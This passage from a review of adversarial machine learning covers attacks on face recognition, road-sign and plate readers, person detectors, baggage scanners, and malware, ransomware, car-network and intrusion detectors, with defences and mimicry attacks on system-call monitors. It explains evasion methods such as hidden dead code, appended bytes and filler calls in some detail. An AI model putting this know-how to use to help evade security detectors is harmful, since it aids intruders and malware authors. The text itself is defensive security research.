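A pattern that must work in many views usually needs larger changes, so people can often see it. It is also designed only for the views that the attacker simulated, which may not include real fog, creased cloth or a different lens.

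### Spectacle frames and face recognition

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, used visible changes instead of trying to hide them. They printed patterns on spectacle frames, which cover about 6.5% of a face picture, and allowed any colour within that area. They calculated each pattern from a set of photographs of the wearer, instead of a single one, so that it would work for slightly different poses.

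The calculation includes two penalties meant to help the pattern survive printing. One discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras blur sharp transitions. The other discourages colours the printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so the product is zero if the colour matches any of them.

Three of the researchers wore the frames at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows. The networks failed to recognise the wearer in at least 80% of the photographs. Impersonating a chosen person, which an intruder would have to do to get through a guarded door, was less reliable. The networks identified one of the men as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his photographs, but another pairing of wearer and target worked in only about 16%.

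The researchers had full access to the networks, which only had to tell apart people on a fixed list. Newer systems may be harder to fool this way. Borsukiewicz (2026) notes that modern algorithms use information from the whole face, and that earlier work found them highly robust even when the most informative pixels were obscured. Borsukiewicz also proposes camouflage for the face itself, partly because adversarial glasses and clothes are hard to reproduce.

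Tests on live systems may also give different results from tests on stored pictures. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of testing disguises on a live system with earlier computing research. It concluded that calculated digital perturbations work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

### Road signs and number plates

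In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues placed black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They computed the stickers' positions and shades from photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles, and from artificially altered photographs.

In a controlled test, the classifier misread the sign as a speed limit in every photograph taken from fixed positions. In video from a car driving towards the sign at up to about 20 mph, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The effect on a driver would depend on how the vehicle combines its readings. With ten independent frames, the chance of at least one correct reading is 1 − 0.848¹⁰, or about 81%, but a majority vote would almost always choose the speed limit. The frames are not really independent,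 because a sticker that works at 30 metres probably also works at 29.

The experiment also gave the classifier pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a vehicle must first find the sign in the whole scene. In a later study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the same group attacked YOLOv2, a detector that both finds and classifies objects. It missed the altered sign in over 85% of frames in the laboratory and in 63.5% outdoors. The lower rate outdoors is a reason to be cautious about rates from indoor tests.

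Number plates present a similar problem, with an added legal restriction. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) put a calculated pattern on a frame around the plate to attack fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader. They examined both disrupting the reading and impersonating another plate. Impersonation is more troubling for other people because the police or a toll company could hold an innocent driver responsible. The attack was white-box, so it is stronger evidence about fast-alpr than about commercial cameras whose software outsiders cannot inspect.

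RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, concluded in a report that attacks designed to hide objects from military systems pose less risk than academic work implies. These attacks demand a lot of knowledge and often an unrealistic way of reaching the target, and cheaper methods tend to work better. Covering a vehicle with a tarpaulin, for example, requires no gradient calculations. RAND also recommends combining data from different kinds of sensor, since a pattern designed to fool one may not affect another.

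### Hiding a person from a detector

A person detector locates people in an image without identifying them. It divides the image into regions, gives each one a score for containing an object, and draws a box around a person when the score passes a threshold. Without a box, the surveillance software may have nothing to track, count or report, although the recording still shows the person.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a printed patch about 40 cm square to lower YOLOv2's object score in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. Their program pasted the patch onto people in photographs at varying sizes, angles and brightnesses, and adjusted it to reduce the score. Lowering the object score worked better than lowering the score for the label "person". On test photographs, at a threshold where YOLOv2 found everyone in the comparison without a patch, it found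 about 26% of people with the best patch and about 87% with a patch of random noise.

The comparison with noise shows that most of the effect came from the calculated pattern, not from covering part of the body. However, these rates come from digital pictures with the patch pasted in. The team's video shows that a printed copy can hide a person, but not how often it does. The World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) told readers that they could become invisible to such cameras by printing the patch and hanging it round their neck, a claim that goes well beyond results for one patch and one detector.

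Clothing makers and artists have since put similar patterns on garments, and a few outsiders have tested them. Simon Weckert, an artist, tested his camouflage shirt on YOLO, the family of detectors that Thys and colleagues attacked. In Gizmodo's *Trend Alert*, a reporter repeated the result with a similar detector in a web browser, which boxed distant passers-by but not the man wearing the shirt in the foreground. In Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked in front of an ordinary smart camera, which failed to detect her in any of the garments from two brands. The camera still detected a person wearing reflective glasses, but the glasses stopped an iPhone from recognising the wearer's face.

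The glasses show why buyers need to know which step a product attacks. A shirt that suppresses the person detector may leave a separate face-recognition program working normally, and blocking face recognition doesn't stop a camera from counting people. These reviews were informal tests on one or two devices.

### Objects in baggage scans

Colour and texture are useless against an X-ray scanner, because the image depends on how much of the beam gets through. For one material, the share that gets through is e^(−μd), where d is the thickness and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. When objects overlap, the shares multiply. If a knife lets through a fifth of the beam and a metal plate above it lets through half, the scanner records a tenth where they overlap.

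*X-Adv* (2023) changes the shape of a metal object placed in a bag to attack software that looks for prohibited items in X-ray images. It simulates the scanner with differentiable formulas, so a program can calculate how each small change in shape alters the detector's score. A second program uses trial and error to search for a position for the object in the luggage, because the contents overlap in complicated ways. The researchers 3D-printed the objects and scanned them with a commercial X-ray inspection machine.

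Scanning real objects is a more realistic test than pasting shapes into stored scans. But the detectors were research models trained on data the researchers chose, and they used the scanner mainly to produce images. An attacker also has little control over how a bag settles on the belt. At an airport, an operator who sees an odd piece of metal on the screen can open the bag, whatever the software reports.

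### The noRecognition project in 2026

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, presented a project called noRecognition at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas, in August 2026. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to generate a pattern, check whether detection software still finds the person or vehicle wearing it, and adjust the pattern if so. Swearingen told TechCrunch that he had run about 31 million tests over a year. His patterns could defeat all eleven open-source detectors he tried, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He said these included software used in systems associated with Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

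The project's own dashboard presents the results more cautiously. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* (2026), a commentary that praises its openness, reports that nearly all the results come from digital pictures with a simulated printer and camera. No single pattern defeats all eleven detectors. Swearingen's claim could still hold if different patterns defeat different detectors, but a shirt has one pattern and its wearer rarely knows which software a camera runs.

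| What noRecognition tested | Reported result | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5, a common person detector | 90% not detected | Simulated |
| Face detection | 86% not detected | Simulated |
| Detector extracted from a real surveillance camera | 61.7% not detected (148 of 240) | Simulated |
| Toyota Yaris driven past a Flock camera | Swearingen reported no detection | One public test |

The project compares each pattern with a plain black panel of the same size, which is a good control because any large enough print may hide a person by covering them. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* notes that the tests assumed full access to the detectors. The tests also counted a person as undetected when the confidence score fell below 0.25. An operator could lower that threshold and recover some of the missed people, but would get more false detections. The search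 tried millions of patterns, and if it used the same 240 pictures to choose the best one, the 61.7% would be too high for new pictures.

Even with a 61.7% success rate, a wearer would often be detected. If a camera captured five independent frames, the chance of avoiding detection in all of them would be 0.617⁵, or about 9%. The true chance is probably higher because real video frames resemble each other, but a camera would record far more than five frames of a person walking across a square.

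For the road test on 7 August, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Flock Safety's cameras record passing vehicles in thousands of American communities. The pattern covered the bodywork but not the number plate, because obscuring a plate is illegal, as Bitdefender explains. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, but according to the commentary on his dashboard, the wheels were a problem.

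The evidence for that success comes from Swearingen. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* found no independent audit, raw logs or complete video, and Assodigitale also notes that the camera's alert logs are unpublished. A single drive proves little, because a pattern that hid the car only half the time would have an even chance of passing the test. A convincing trial would repeat the drive many times and let someone else read the camera's records. It would also include drives without the wrap, because a camera that sometimes misses an unwrapped Yaris could make any pattern seem to work.

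Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the answer. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for his printed clothing by 4 September, against a goal of $5,000. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) suggests that such clothing may be mostly security theatre without serious testing.

Patterns may also stop working when the software changes. In 2010 Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up meant to confuse face detectors, and he now warns that those looks no longer work. According to Fast Company Middle East, Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This protects the patterns only until he sells them, because an operator can then buy a shirt.

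### T-shirts printed with faces

Researchers at the Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences in Germany studied shirts printed with a human face that the wearer wanted the camera to find. Using such a shirt to fool a camera is a presentation attack, in which someone shows a biometric sensor a fake in place of the real trait. The error occurs after the detector correctly finds the printed face, when the system treats it as the face of the person at the gate.

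Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* describes a test of shirts printed with faces. Researchers took more than 1,600 photographs of eight people wearing 100 different shirts in various poses, then ran three common open-source face detectors on the images. The average detection rate was above 99% for every pose. When the wearer hid their own face with a hand, a mask or a tilt of the head, a recognition system would probably match the face on the shirt instead. An attacker can make such a shirt cheaply and hide it under a jacket until it is needed, which is harder with a paper mask. Border authorities had already identified these shirts as a possible risk.

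None of this requires a gradient or any knowledge of the model. Adversarial training would not help, because the detector is already giving the right answer.

The researchers proposed checking where the face is on the body. Their program runs a face detector and a person detector on the same picture and compares their positions. A real face should be at the top of the body, so one in the middle of the chest is suspicious. The check made no errors on their collection, which included 152 pictures of people presenting themselves honestly.

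That result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Zero errors in 152 pictures is consistent with a true false alarm rate as high as about 2%, which would mean up to 200 wrongly stopped travellers a day at a border crossing that handles 10,000. A parent carrying a baby against their chest would be a natural test case for false alarms. The check also depends on a person detector, the component that Thys and colleagues learned to suppress. Someone could try to combine a printed face with a pattern that hides the body, so the system needs a rule for a face with no detected body. Rejecting it would be the safe choice at a passport gate.

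### Privacy and security

People who make anti-surveillance clothing mostly defend it as a way to refuse automatic tracking. Swearingen describes his project as a way to "opt out of being tracked" and says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might log who was there. Weckert made his shirt after Berlin police installed object-recognition cameras near the Kottbusser Tor underground station. In 404 Media's *This Digital Camouflage Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, he says that software which analyses behaviour differs from a person watching a screen and could single out homeless people lying on the ground.

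The argument is strongest where the camera's owner collects records of everyone. A human guard can follow only a few people, while software can build a searchable history of every passer-by. A garment that defeats only the software leaves the footage intact, so the police can still review it after a crime. Camera mistakes matter too, since officers have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after a plate reader error.

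A pattern that hides a protester also hides a burglar from an alarm that depends on detecting people. The damage is greatest where software has replaced the guard, because nobody looks at the footage until later. Face-printed shirts are harder to defend on privacy grounds, since they may put someone else's identity into the record, as a copied number plate does.

The two kinds of user also face different consequences when an attack fails. A traveller wearing a shirt printed with a face may be stopped at the gate and learn at once that it didn't work. A protester in a patterned hoodie gets no warning, and may take risks in front of a camera that has been recording them all along. An unusual pattern can make the wearer easier to follow, because anyone reviewing the footage can search for the hoodie.

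## Laboratory experiments on malware and network traffic detectors

Someone who alters a malicious program or a stream of network packets has less freedom than the designer of a patterned hoodie, who can put almost any colour at any point without ruining the garment. One wrong byte in a program's instructions can make it crash, and a computer discards a packet if its checksum, a number calculated from its contents, is wrong.

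A detector's features may also depend on one another, unlike the pixels of a picture. Suppose a network detector records that a connection sent 10 packets, lasted 2 seconds and averaged 5 packets a second. A gradient calculation that treats these numbers like pixels might change them to 11 packets, 2.5 seconds and 6 packets a second. The detector may well score that combination as harmless, but no connection can produce it, because 11 packets in 2.5 seconds average 4.4 a second. An attack that works only in feature space shows that the model has a weakness, but not whether anyone could exploit it.

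*Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples* (Hirano and Kobayashi, 2025) compares detectors by how hard it is to turn altered features back into a working attack. For images, this takes no work. Against a detector that inspects programs without running them, an attacker can often add material to the program. The paper gives the example of MalGAN, which Hu and Tan built to attack a detector that checks which of 160 system functions a program calls. MalGAN only adds calls, because deleting one such as the call that writes files would stop ransomware from working. A detector that monitors a program as it runs is the hardest target, because the attacker needs source code that produces the desired behaviour. Hirano and Kobayashi describe working backwards from behaviour to code as an unsolved problem.

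### Conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for attacks on real objects:

- **Available changes.** The attacker needs changes that someone can actually make to the object. Adding code to an Android app, for example, is much safer than removing it.
- **Preserved function.** The altered object must still do what the attacker wants.
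- **Plausibility.** It should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Resistance to clean-up.** The change must survive any processing that the defender can apply first, such as stripping out code that never runs.

Unlike the limits on pixel changes used for images, none of these conditions restricts how large the change may be. Pierazzi and colleagues also account for side effects:

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

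Here z is the original program, z′ is the altered one, and φ is the software that computes the features. δ is the change the attacker wanted in the features, and η is every other change in them that came with it. If an attacker inserts code for a feature that lowers the suspicion score by 3, but the code also contains a feature that raises the score by 1, the score falls by only 2, so the attacker has to choose code by its total effect.

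Pierazzi and colleagues tested an evasion attack in experiments with about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that looks for features such as permissions, function calls and web addresses in an app's files. They also attacked a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that no single feature counts for much. The attack used knowledge of both models. It copied pieces of code from legitimate apps into malware and placed them behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, but that analysis software can't easily work out. The added code never runs, so the malware still works, and a defender can't safely remove the code without knowing that it never runs.

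The attack got malware past both classifiers and took only a few minutes per app on average. It had to add more features to evade the hardened version. This is strong evidence against detectors that only read an app's files, but much weaker evidence against systems that run the app, since they would observe the malicious behaviour and none of the transplanted code.

### Windows programs read as raw bytes

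Some detectors don't use features chosen by people. MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), is a neural network that reads the bytes of a Windows program directly. An attacker can edit this input, as with an image, but bytes are codes rather than quantities like pixel brightness, so a small change in a byte's value can change its meaning completely. For example, byte 116 can make the processor jump if two values are equal, and byte 117 can make it jump if they are not.

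MalConv first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers. The gradient gives a direction in the space of those numbers, but only 256 points in that space correspond to real bytes. The attacker therefore has to pick the byte that best matches that direction, which loses some of the calculated effect.

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, applied this method to bytes added at the end of a file, which Windows doesn't run. They changed less than 1% of each file's bytes and evaded the network in up to about 60% of cases. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues found that MalConv relied mostly on the file header, which describes the program's layout, rather than the code. They evaded the detector by changing only a few tens of bytes in the header.

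The amount of training data affects how well such attacks work. Suciu, Coull and Johns (*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, 2018) trained the same kind of network on a collection as large as a security company might use, and found some earlier attacks less effective than first reported. A network trained on few files probably learns more accidental patterns, which are easy to exploit.

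Bytes added to the end of a malware file don't affect how it runs, but a defender can remove them by cutting off whatever follows the program proper. This can damage some legitimate installers, which keep their data there. Adding content has also worked outside the laboratory, where researchers got malware past the commercial product Cylance by adding text from a harmless program.

### Ransomware with altered behaviour

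Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Hirano and Kobayashi's detector monitors for this from beneath the operating system, using a thin layer of software called a hypervisor. It records 23 measurements of how a program uses storage and memory during its first 30 seconds, such as how fast it writes and how random the written data look. Adding dead code doesn't help ransomware evade this detector, because the measurements depend only on what the program does.

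They express the attacker's problem as a choice among versions of the source code S:

minimise α·F(S) + β·P(S, V) such that the detector labels the program harmless

F measures how many of the ransomware's functions are lost, and P measures how much slower it runs on a computer V. The constants α and β set how much each loss matters to the attacker. V matters because the same code behaves differently on different machines. On the test computer, the number of encrypted files rose with the number of parallel threads up to three and then fell, but the pattern would differ on a large file server.

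Hirano and Kobayashi modified the leaked code of Conti, a real ransomware program. They varied only how many threads it used, how much of each file it encrypted and how long it paused between files, and tested 24 combinations in an isolated laboratory. The detector caught between 64% and 98% of runs, depending on the combination. Longer pauses did not reliably make the ransomware harder to detect.

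The 64% detection rate may overstate the attack's success. The published rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 tests per combination, and 32 detections in 50 tests are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 50% to 76%. The 64% is also the lowest of 24 such rates, so it is likely to be low partly by chance. Hirano and Kobayashi call the result insufficient for reliable attacks. At a 64% detection rate, ransomware run on three computers would escape detection on all of them about 5% of the time, if detection on each were independent. The detector's training and all the attack tests used computers of one specification.

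### Messages inside a car

The controller area network, or CAN bus, carries messages between a car's control units, such as those for the engine and gears. It has no built-in encryption or authentication, so an attacker who controls one unit can send messages in another's name. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked six detectors that read the contents of these messages. Each was trained on normal traffic either to predict the next message or to reconstruct recent ones, and used the size of its error as the suspicion score.

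The attacker could change only the contents of the malicious messages. The program took a planned attack, followed the gradient to lower the attack's score, and rounded each value to a whole number that fitted the message. In the black-box tests, it calculated the changes on a substitute detector trained on different data. The table covers two detectors, a recurrent network that predicts the next message and CANdito, which reconstructs whole sequences. It gives the share of malicious messages detected under the most successful of three attack methods. In the black-box column, the substitute has the same design as the target.

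| Malicious messages | Detector | Unaltered | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random values | Predictor | 84% | 24% | 59% |
| Random values | CANdito | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| One signal moved gradually to a false value | Predictor | 63% | 12% | 45% |
| One signal moved gradually to a false value | CANdito | 78% | 65% | 76% |
| Old messages inserted again | Predictor | 54% | 16% | 39% |
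| Old messages inserted again | CANdito | 42% | 29% | 38% |

Knowing the exact model helped attackers far more than knowing only its training data. On the set of recordings used for the table, detection fell by up to 60 percentage points in white-box attacks, 39 when the attacker had only the training data, and 43 in black-box attacks. Attackers with only the training data sometimes made detection more likely. When a signal was moving towards zero, changes they calculated on one simple substitute model raised another detector's detection rate from 52% to 68%.

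When the program altered a signal that was moving gradually to a false value, the result often closely resembled a normal message. The detector missed it, but the message no longer carried the false value the attacker wanted. The fall from 63% to 12% therefore overstates the danger, because it counts these nearly harmless messages.

These figures come from more than two hours of driving recorded in a real car, to which Longari and colleagues added artificial attacks. They did not send the altered messages to a moving vehicle. They also used a second set of recordings, in which other researchers had attacked a real car under safety limits. All six detectors caught every unaltered attack in that set. Two of the three attack methods did not evade any detector, while the third cut the simplest detector's detection rate from 100% to about 15%.

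### Traffic from home devices

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors for networks of connected devices, such as smart home equipment. These detectors use 13 features of each connection. An outside attacker can directly set only three: the duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. Another five, such as packets per second, follow from those. The attacker can't change the rest, which include the protocol and the number of packets that come back.

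Debicha and colleagues' method needs no gradient. It calculates the average harmless connection and moves the malicious one towards it in up to ten steps. At each step it tries changing the duration, packets and bytes, separately and in every combination, and pulls impossible values back into the valid range. It stops as soon as a substitute model is fooled. To keep the substitute separate from the target, they gave the attacker one half of each of two public datasets and the defender the other.

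All the detectors scored above 90% before the attack. One of the strongest was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It caught 100% of unaltered floods meant to overload a device in one dataset and 96% in the other. After the attack, it caught 14% and 38%. The average change in duration was at most about 1.2 seconds.

The evasion was simulated, because the attack program altered the record of a connection and the detectors scored the altered record. A real device might reply to an extra packet and so change the number of packets coming back, a feature the calculation holds fixed. Both halves of each dataset came from the same laboratory network. An outsider who had to build a similar network would probably end up with a poorer substitute.

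### Attacks guided by the detector's workload

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, tried to avoid both substitute models and repeated queries. They made small changes to network traffic and monitored signs of the intrusion detector's workload, such as its response time and its processor and memory use. They then used statistical tests to identify the traffic features that seemed to affect these signs most, including duration and bytes per second. After they altered these features, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 97% to 44%.

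The fall in accuracy is a poor measure of what an attacker could do, because the procedure Ennaji and colleagues published alters every sample, including harmless traffic that an attacker wouldn't normally control. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 97% to 48%. Altering only the malicious traffic would have left the number of false alarms unchanged and lowered precision only to about 94%.

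The procedure also changes each chosen feature separately, without recalculating the ones that depend on it. The chosen features included both packets per second and total packets, so the altered values may describe connections that can't exist. The procedure ends by injecting the altered samples into the network, but values like these are better evidence about the model than about real packets. Few outsiders could also read the processor and memory use of the machine that runs the detector.

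### Packet timing and autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. If it was trained only on normal traffic, it reconstructs unusual traffic badly, so a detector can use the size of the error as a suspicion score. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) studied PANDA, an attack on such detectors that Swain and colleagues published in 2024.

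PANDA writes each packet as a row of 235 bits and stacks 235 packets into a square black-and-white picture, which the fast gradient sign method can alter as it would a photograph. PANDA allows changes only to the 32 columns that hold the time since the previous packet, so addresses and lengths stay the same. Each row can be turned back into a packet, so the method appears to meet the requirement that an attack produce real packets.

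Bunzel and Siwakoti found that the attack worked on the picture of the traffic held in the computer's memory but mostly failed once they saved the altered traffic to an ordinary capture file. When they read the file back, the traffic's score returned to nearly its original level. They explain that the file stores times in whole microseconds and that each packet must come after the one before, which partly undoes the changes. The size of the step is probably another cause. Each bit is 0 or 1, and they found that a step of 0.5 worked best, so every changed bit ends up at one half, which no packet can carry.

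### Retraining on evasive samples

The simplest defence is to add altered attacks to the training data. Longari and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on a detector for a car's Ethernet network. Gradient attacks cut the share of attacks it caught to as little as 2%, and retraining on altered examples restored the share to about 98%. Longari and colleagues mention no new attack calculated against the retrained model, so the 98% shows only that the detector had learned to recognise examples it had been trained on.

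Retraining also requires labelled attacks. A detector that learns only from normal traffic, like the six on the CAN bus, has no malicious class to add the new examples to. Where retraining is possible, Debicha and colleagues note that, as with image classifiers, it takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on harmless inputs, which here means more false alarms.

### Separate detectors for altered traffic

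A defender can put a filter in front of the main model instead of changing the model itself. Debicha and colleagues trained 13 small models, one per feature, to recognise connections that their own attack had altered, and combined the models' votes in two ways. The table gives the average share of altered attacks that the defender detected.

| Defender's main model | No filter | Filter with Bayesian voting | Filter with Dempster-Shafer voting |
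| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

Even with the filter, between a quarter and two-fifths of altered attacks got through. In one pairing of attacker and defender, Bayesian voting lowered detection from 50% to 39%. These rates exclude harmless connections that the filter wrongly flags, which would add false alarms. Debicha and colleagues trained and tested the filter on the same attack method, so an attacker who knew about the filter and avoided the signs it looks for might evade it more often.

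Bunzel and Siwakoti reported much higher figures for their two detectors of altered timing. The first measures what share of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the timing columns, and raises an alarm if the share is at least 16%. In a test on 39,058 unaltered windows of 235 packets and the same number of altered ones, it raised two false alarms and missed 111 altered windows.

The detector had a serious weakness on one smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans, which are both ways of looking for openings in a device. These scans barely affected the overall rate because there were so few of them. The detector missed only 111 windows in total, so the two groups can't have contained more than about 150 windows between them.

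The filter produces few false alarms, about 50 per million windows. The autoencoder beneath it would produce about 50,000 per million, because Bunzel and Siwakoti set its threshold so that 5% of normal training windows would exceed it.

Their second detector uses only packet times, and they tested it on traffic that had passed through a capture file. It missed 19 of 1,342 altered windows and raised one false alarm on 1,342 unaltered ones. But by then the altered traffic had lost most of its disguise, so the autoencoder would probably have caught much of it without the second detector.

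Evading an autoencoder means lowering its reconstruction error, but the attack formula that Bunzel and Siwakoti print for their main test raises the error, and they chose the step size at which the error was highest. If they ran the attack as printed, it made the traffic look more abnormal, so detecting it shows little about whether the detectors would catch traffic altered to look normal. They also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the new detectors, and they acknowledge that someone who targeted the detectors or altered other parts of the packets might evade them.

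### Monotonic classifiers

Many attacks on malware detectors work by adding harmless content. A monotonic classifier blocks these attacks because adding content can never lower its suspicion score g. Formally, if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then g(x′) ≥ g(x). A file that scores above the threshold stays above it however much the attacker adds, whereas a certificate for images covers only changes up to a certain size.

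For a linear model, the rule means that no weight may be negative. In the invented spam filter from earlier, "prize" counts +2, "click" +1 and "meeting" −1, and the filter blocks any message that scores 3 or more. A monotonic version would give "meeting" a weight of 0. The message with "prize" and "click" twice each would then score 6 no matter how many times the sender added "meeting".

The filter blocks genuine messages that contain each of the three words once, which now score 3 instead of 2. The owner can raise the threshold to 4 to let them through, but then a spam message with one "prize" and one "click" also gets through, because the filter can no longer distinguish it from the genuine ones.

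In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) used more than a million Windows programs to measure how much detection is lost by making a classifier monotonic. At a 1% false alarm rate, their classifier caught 62% of malware newer than its training files, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with no restriction on its features. The comparison used unaltered malware, and an attacker who can add content freely might push the ordinary classifier's rate far lower. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to neural networks, including MalConv, by forbidding negative weights.

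The guarantee covers all additions, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by searching for better ones, but it doesn't cover removal or rewriting. The spammer who misspells "prize" cuts the score from 6 to 2, and a malware author can compress or encrypt a program so that suspicious parts no longer appear in the file. The designer must also choose features that additions can't reduce. The number of suspicious function calls meets this requirement, but their share of all calls doesn't, because adding harmless calls lowers it.

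The approach suits detectors of malicious content better than detectors of abnormal behaviour. On the CAN bus, an engine speed can be suspicious because it is too high or too low, so neither a higher nor a lower value is always more dangerous. The same is true of packet timing, since an attacker can make traffic look normal by speeding it up or slowing it down.

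## Experiments in imitating normal behaviour

An anomaly detector has no list of malicious signs to count, so it can't resist harmless additions the way a monotonic classifier can. An attacker can add harmless activity until the combination resembles the detector's profile of normal behaviour, often without changing what the attack does. Researchers have tried this against increasingly elaborate detectors since the early 2000s.

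### Short sequences of system calls

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program, and each request is a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues used these calls to define a program's normal behaviour. The immune system's ability to recognise foreign matter it has never met before inspired their approach.

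The method slides a short window along a program's system calls and records which calls follow which. In the worked example, the normal sequence is "open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close" and the window covers four calls. If "open" replaces the second "mmap", the new sequence contains four pairs of calls that are not in the record, out of a possible 18, which gives a mismatch rate of 22%.

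The researchers built a record for sendmail, a program that delivers email, by sending it 112 test messages. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the record needed only about 1,500 entries. Programs repeat the same sequences of calls far more than the researchers had expected, which is why such a simple record can work.

Three attacks on sendmail and one on a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same mail to each other, scored 1.8%, higher than two of the four attacks, so no threshold could have caught all the attacks without raising an alarm for the fault. Forrest and colleagues used messages they had written themselves, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms a busy mail server would cause.

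### Fitting an attack into permitted sequences

The profile contains the names and order of system calls but not their arguments, such as which file a program opens. Opening a shared library and opening the password file therefore look identical. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, listed this among several ways to hide an attack and worked out a general method for finding others.

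Suppose a simplified detector checks only pairs of neighbouring calls, and its record of permitted pairs contains "open, read", "read, write" and "write, close". An attacker wants to open a file and write to it, but "open, write" is not in the record. The attacker can insert a read of zero bytes, which does nothing, between the two calls. The sequence becomes "open, read, write", which contains only permitted pairs.

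Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as filler of this kind. An attacker can often make a call fail, for example by giving it an invalid file name. The detectors Wagner and Soto knew of recorded that the program had made the call, but not whether it had failed.

A window of six calls makes it much harder to find suitable filler by hand, so they had a program search for it. Let A be the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's aim, including versions with filler. A mimicry attack exists if the two sets have at least one sequence in common:

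A ∩ M ≠ ∅

The detector checks calls in windows of six, so whether it accepts the next call depends only on the previous five. The search program can therefore represent the detector as a map of a few thousand states, each with a list of permitted next calls. It then looks for a route that includes the attacker's calls in the right order. This search took less than a second in tests.

Wagner and Soto tried imitating normal behaviour to evade pH, a successor to Forrest's detector that also slows down suspicious programs. The delay doubles with each mismatch among the last 128 system calls, so ten mismatches slow a call by 1,024 units of time. They trained pH on two days of large downloads from a file server, then chose a publicly available attack on the server more or less at random. pH detected the unmodified attack.

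The first search found no hidden version of the attack, because three of the attack's calls never appeared in the server's normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack's goal from opening an interactive session with full control of the machine to adding an administrator account to the password file. The new attack needed only eight calls, all of which the server sometimes made. The program found a sequence of about 135 calls, roughly 127 of them filler, that caused no mismatches.

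The failed first search shows why a defender can't rely on such a result. The result proves that one set of harmful sequences can't get through, but the attacker can choose a harm that the defender left out of M.

Wagner and Soto acknowledge that their test had limits. They used a stricter program than pH to check the hidden sequence against the record of normal behaviour, but did not build the sequence into a working attack. They also assumed that an attacker could take control of the server without making any unusual calls, and tested only one attack on one program. The study is good evidence that the record allowed too much, but weaker evidence about how hard this would be for a real intruder to exploit.

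They recommended that detectors also check the arguments of calls and whether the calls succeed. Later systems added these and other details, such as the chain of functions that led to each call, and researchers then partly automated mimicry attacks by analysing the program's code. Checking more details leaves the attacker fewer ways to imitate normal behaviour, but it also makes normal behaviour look more varied, which tends to cause more false alarms.

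### Packets that match a network's usual traffic

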